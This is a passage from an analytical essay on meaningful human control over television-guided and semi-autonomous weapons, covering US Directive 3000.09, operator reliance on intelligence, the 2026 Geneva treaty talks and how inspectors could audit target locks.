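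Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for different reasons. It called for the Pentagon's reviews to be transparent and for waivers to be rare. The directive allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Greater transparency would have little effect on semi-autonomous weapons, which do not go through those reviews.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Just Security describes a White House memorandum, apparently the same order, that gives the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

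### Can the pilot rely on what others know?

Defenders of these weapons can reasonably object that judging a lock by the seeker's picture ignores how air attacks work. Analysts study the area, controllers watch it, a pod or a drone supplies a better view, and the rules of engagement exclude whole classes of target. The pilot only needs the screen to pick out the object that these other people have identified.

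Most of what people know comes from others. A surgeon can make an informed decision to remove a tumour by relying on a scan and a laboratory report, without having done the biopsy. The law also expects this kind of reliance. Quéguiner says that those who decide on attacks mostly work from indirect information and do not need personal knowledge of the target. He adds that each link in the chain has its own responsibility, so an intelligence service answers for unreliable reports. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, an article by Voss, a US Air Force Reserve intelligence officer, likewise describes decision-makers as relying on intelligence to determine whether a target is a military objective.

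Good outside information also makes the operator's visual task easier, because picking out a known target can take fewer lines than judging an unfamiliar one, as it did with the ships at China Lake.

The argument is strong for the bridge. For a moving target, it depends on every link holding. Suppose a report of enemy tanks is right 95 per cent of the time, the tanks are still there 95 per cent of the time, and the pilot puts the crosshairs on the reported column and not another one 90 per cent of the time. If these are independent, all three hold in

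$$0.95 \times 0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 0.81$$

or about four attacks in five. Everyone in the chain could be doing a good job, and nearly one lock in five would still fall on something other than the reported tanks. (Some of those would be other enemy vehicles, so the share of unlawful targets would be lower.)

The picture on the screen confirms the target only if it would probably have looked different had the briefing been wrong. At 14 lines per vehicle, a column of tractors would often look different from a column of tanks. At five lines it might not. Looking should then make the pilot no surer of the target, but there is a danger that it will.

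The whole-system argument holds when the outside information is specific, recent and passed on with its uncertainties, or when the picture is clear enough to show that the information is wrong. At Djakovica, the control aircraft's report may have repeated what pilots had said earlier. At Uruzgan, a few unclear pixels came to be described as a rifle as the report was passed on.

### When the choice is a formality

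The opposing view is that a person can select a target without anything they know affecting which object the weapon hits. Because that person pressed the switch, the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous and a named individual is responsible.

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts studied air-defence systems in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021). Missile batteries and ships have had automatic modes for decades, with human operators formally approving or supervising their engagements. Bode and Watts found that the operators' role had often shrunk to very little, because they had seconds to decide and could not easily question what the system told them. They thought meaningful control required operators to understand how the system works, where it is weak and what the situation is, and to be able to scrutinise the machine's choice without trusting it too much.

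A Maverick's tracker does not propose targets, so its pilot has more to do than an air-defence operator. But the same worry applies. At two or five lines, the pilot's choices might nearly always match those of a simple rule, such as "lock onto the most vehicle-like shape near the reported position". In that case the pilot, however conscientious, would add no judgement about what the object was.

Newer weapons can make the human step smaller still. Just Security describes weapons that can work alone but that armed forces run as semi-autonomous through doctrine and policy. Anduril, which makes the Altius drone, said in 2023 that the drone could find a potential target but that an operator had to make the final decision to engage or abort. Whether that decision involves any judgement depends on what the operator sees and how long they have to decide, so two units with the same drone and approval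 button could differ widely in how often operators abort for a good reason.

A human's presence doesn't show that the choice was informed, but it doesn't follow that the human contributed nothing, although some supporters of this argument want that conclusion. Even a pilot who can't identify the target chooses the road, the moment and whether to attack at all, and may refuse because of something on the radio or a feeling that the column is moving oddly. A court or a commander can also question the pilot afterwards.

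Refusals are the practical test of whether operators are making an informed choice. If operators sometimes decline a lock, and do so more often when the target is wrong, their judgement is helping to identify targets. A lack of refusals is harder to interpret, because the operators may have had excellent briefings or may be approving every lock without assessing the target.

### Compared with what?

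A pilot with no seeker would still have attacked the column, probably with unguided bombs. On this view, the seeker's operator should be compared with that pilot, and the operator's weapon is much more accurate.

Suppose half of a pilot's unguided bombs land within a distance $C$ of the aim point, scattered evenly in all directions. The chance that one bomb lands within a smaller distance $r$ is

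$$p = 1 - 2^{-(r/C)^2}$$

If $C$ is 60 metres and a bomb has to land within $r = 5$ metres of a tank to destroy it, each bomb has about a 0.5 per cent chance. An even chance of destroying the tank takes $(C/r)^2$ bombs, or 144. If ten metres is close enough, it takes 36. Most of those bombs miss the tank and fall on whoever is nearby. With a guided missile that hits what the pilot locks onto, the pilot could choose the wrong target one time in five and still kill far fewer bystanders. Article 57 gives this comparison some support, since it requires attackers to choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians.

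The two kinds of weapon fail differently, however. An unguided bomb usually misses the tank it is aimed at, while a guided missile usually hits its target even when that target is a bus. A commander who would never bomb a single vehicle on a crowded road may also agree to fire one missile at it, so a guided attack should sometimes be compared with no attack rather than with an unguided one. Even when a guided attack does less harm than the alternative, the operator's choice of target may not be an informed one.

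The other comparison is with software that identifies the target itself. Some lawyers argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it, so a machine could lawfully do it if it did it as well as a human. Software doesn't get tired or stick to a first impression formed through the canopy, and it may well outperform a busy pilot at recognising familiar vehicle types from a fixed set of pictures. But it would have the same number of video lines across the target to work with, and without the radio traffic and the briefing it would have less information than the pilot about everything outside the frame.

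A fair trial would give people and software the same recorded approaches and background information, include plenty of harmless vehicles, and let both decline to lock. It would count wrong locks and missed targets separately.

### What "meaningful human control" would require

Article 36, a British group named after the Protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, put the phrase "meaningful human control" into wide use in 2013. In later work with the scholar Heather Roff, the group called for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and its surroundings, time for human judgement and intervention, and accountability. The information requirement goes further than Directive 3000.09 because it covers the context of the attack as well as the state of the weapon.

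Since 2021, the Red Cross has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently foresee. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, with a human able to supervise and intervene.

A television-guided missile easily satisfies most of those limits. It automates very few decisions, and it attacks one object, close to where the operator pointed it, within a minute. Because the limits restrict only what a machine may do between the human decision and the impact, they would not stop an operator from locking onto a bus.

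Neither phrase has a settled meaning. Just Security notes that "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no formal or agreed definition, and that the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. That flexibility is reasonable for ships defending themselves against missiles, but it also makes it hard to say when anyone has fallen short. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* reports that lawyers writing about software that helps choose targets have so far concentrated on the operators' time, knowledge and biases. The quality of what the operators look at may therefore be getting less attention than it should.

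### The treaty talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon. Its member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva in November 2026 and did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

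*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is an openly pro-treaty account of the week. Russia held up the agenda on the Monday, but a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By mid-conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for such an instrument.

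At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed. The instrument's contents and legal force remain open. Løvold holds the United States partly responsible because it had also worked to weaken the text.

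In the middle of that week, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) had warned states to act now to preserve meaningful human control. On 24 November, the ICRC's president addressed the UN Security Council. Spoljaric (2026) says in *ICRC president* that no weapon, technology or method of war should put fighting beyond the limits of human control.

Even a strong treaty might not have covered most seeker weapons, since the talks are about weapons that select targets themselves. But much would depend on how the treaty defined selection by a human. If any press of a switch counts, a manufacturer can keep a weapon outside the rules by adding a switch. A definition based on what the operator could see and how long the operator had would be harder to evade, and it would also apply to a pilot with a five-line picture.

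### What an inspector could learn from the records

Suppose an outside inspector wants to know how informed a particular lock was, and the armed forces hand over everything they have.

The seeker's video would be the most useful item. The inspector could count the video lines covering the target, measure its contrast, work out how much ground was in view, and time how long the object was on the screen before the lock. If the target covered three lines, the operator could hardly have identified it from that picture, regardless of what is in the report. The video would also show whether the crosshairs moved between several objects before settling on one.

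A recording of the seeker video would not show what the operator was looking at or thinking. An inspector who already knows the outcome tends to see more in the video than the pilot did, as with the tractors at Djakovica. The copy must also be faithful, since playback speed alone changed the public account of the Grdelica strike. For a missile without a data link, the useful recording stops at launch.

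Logs could fill some of the gaps. They might include the field of view, the range, the times at which the operator locked and fired, and where the pod and the seeker were pointing. Radio recordings would show what others had told the operator and how much uncertainty was dropped as reports were relayed. Aircrew at China Lake needed about four seconds to take in a new picture. If an operator approved every target within a second of its appearing, the approvals were probably a formality, unless the operator had already been watching the same object on another screen.

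Directive 3000.09 requires the services to certify that operators have had training in the system and its use, but a certificate alone would not show which vehicles an operator could recognise. An inspector would want the scores from the training records, particularly how often the operator had called a harmless vehicle hostile, which can be measured only if the course included harmless vehicles.

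The best single check is probably to rerun the decision. The inspector would show the original clip, at the same speed and screen size, to perhaps twenty similar operators who don't know the outcome. The inspector would mix in other clips, many of them of harmless vehicles, so that the operators couldn't guess which one mattered. Each operator would say what the object was, how sure they were and whether they would fire. If only half said "tank", the picture alone did not justify the lock. The inspector could then measure what the briefing had added by running the test with and without it.

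Judging a whole force takes far more cases. If reviewers check $n$ locks chosen at random and find no wrong ones, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true error rate is below about $3/n$. At that confidence level, 30 locks with no errors put the rate below about 10 per cent, and 300 put it below about 1 per cent. The sample must include successful strikes and passes on which the operator declined. Somebody also has to establish what each object was, which may mean going to the site, as Haun did.

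The first obstacle would be getting the records. The directive calls for technologies and data sources that "relevant personnel" can audit, and it tells the Pentagon's testing office to set standards for collecting data once a weapon is in service. It does not mention outside inspectors or require anyone to keep the seeker's video. Outsiders may have to sue to get even a redacted report, as a newspaper did after the Kabul strike.
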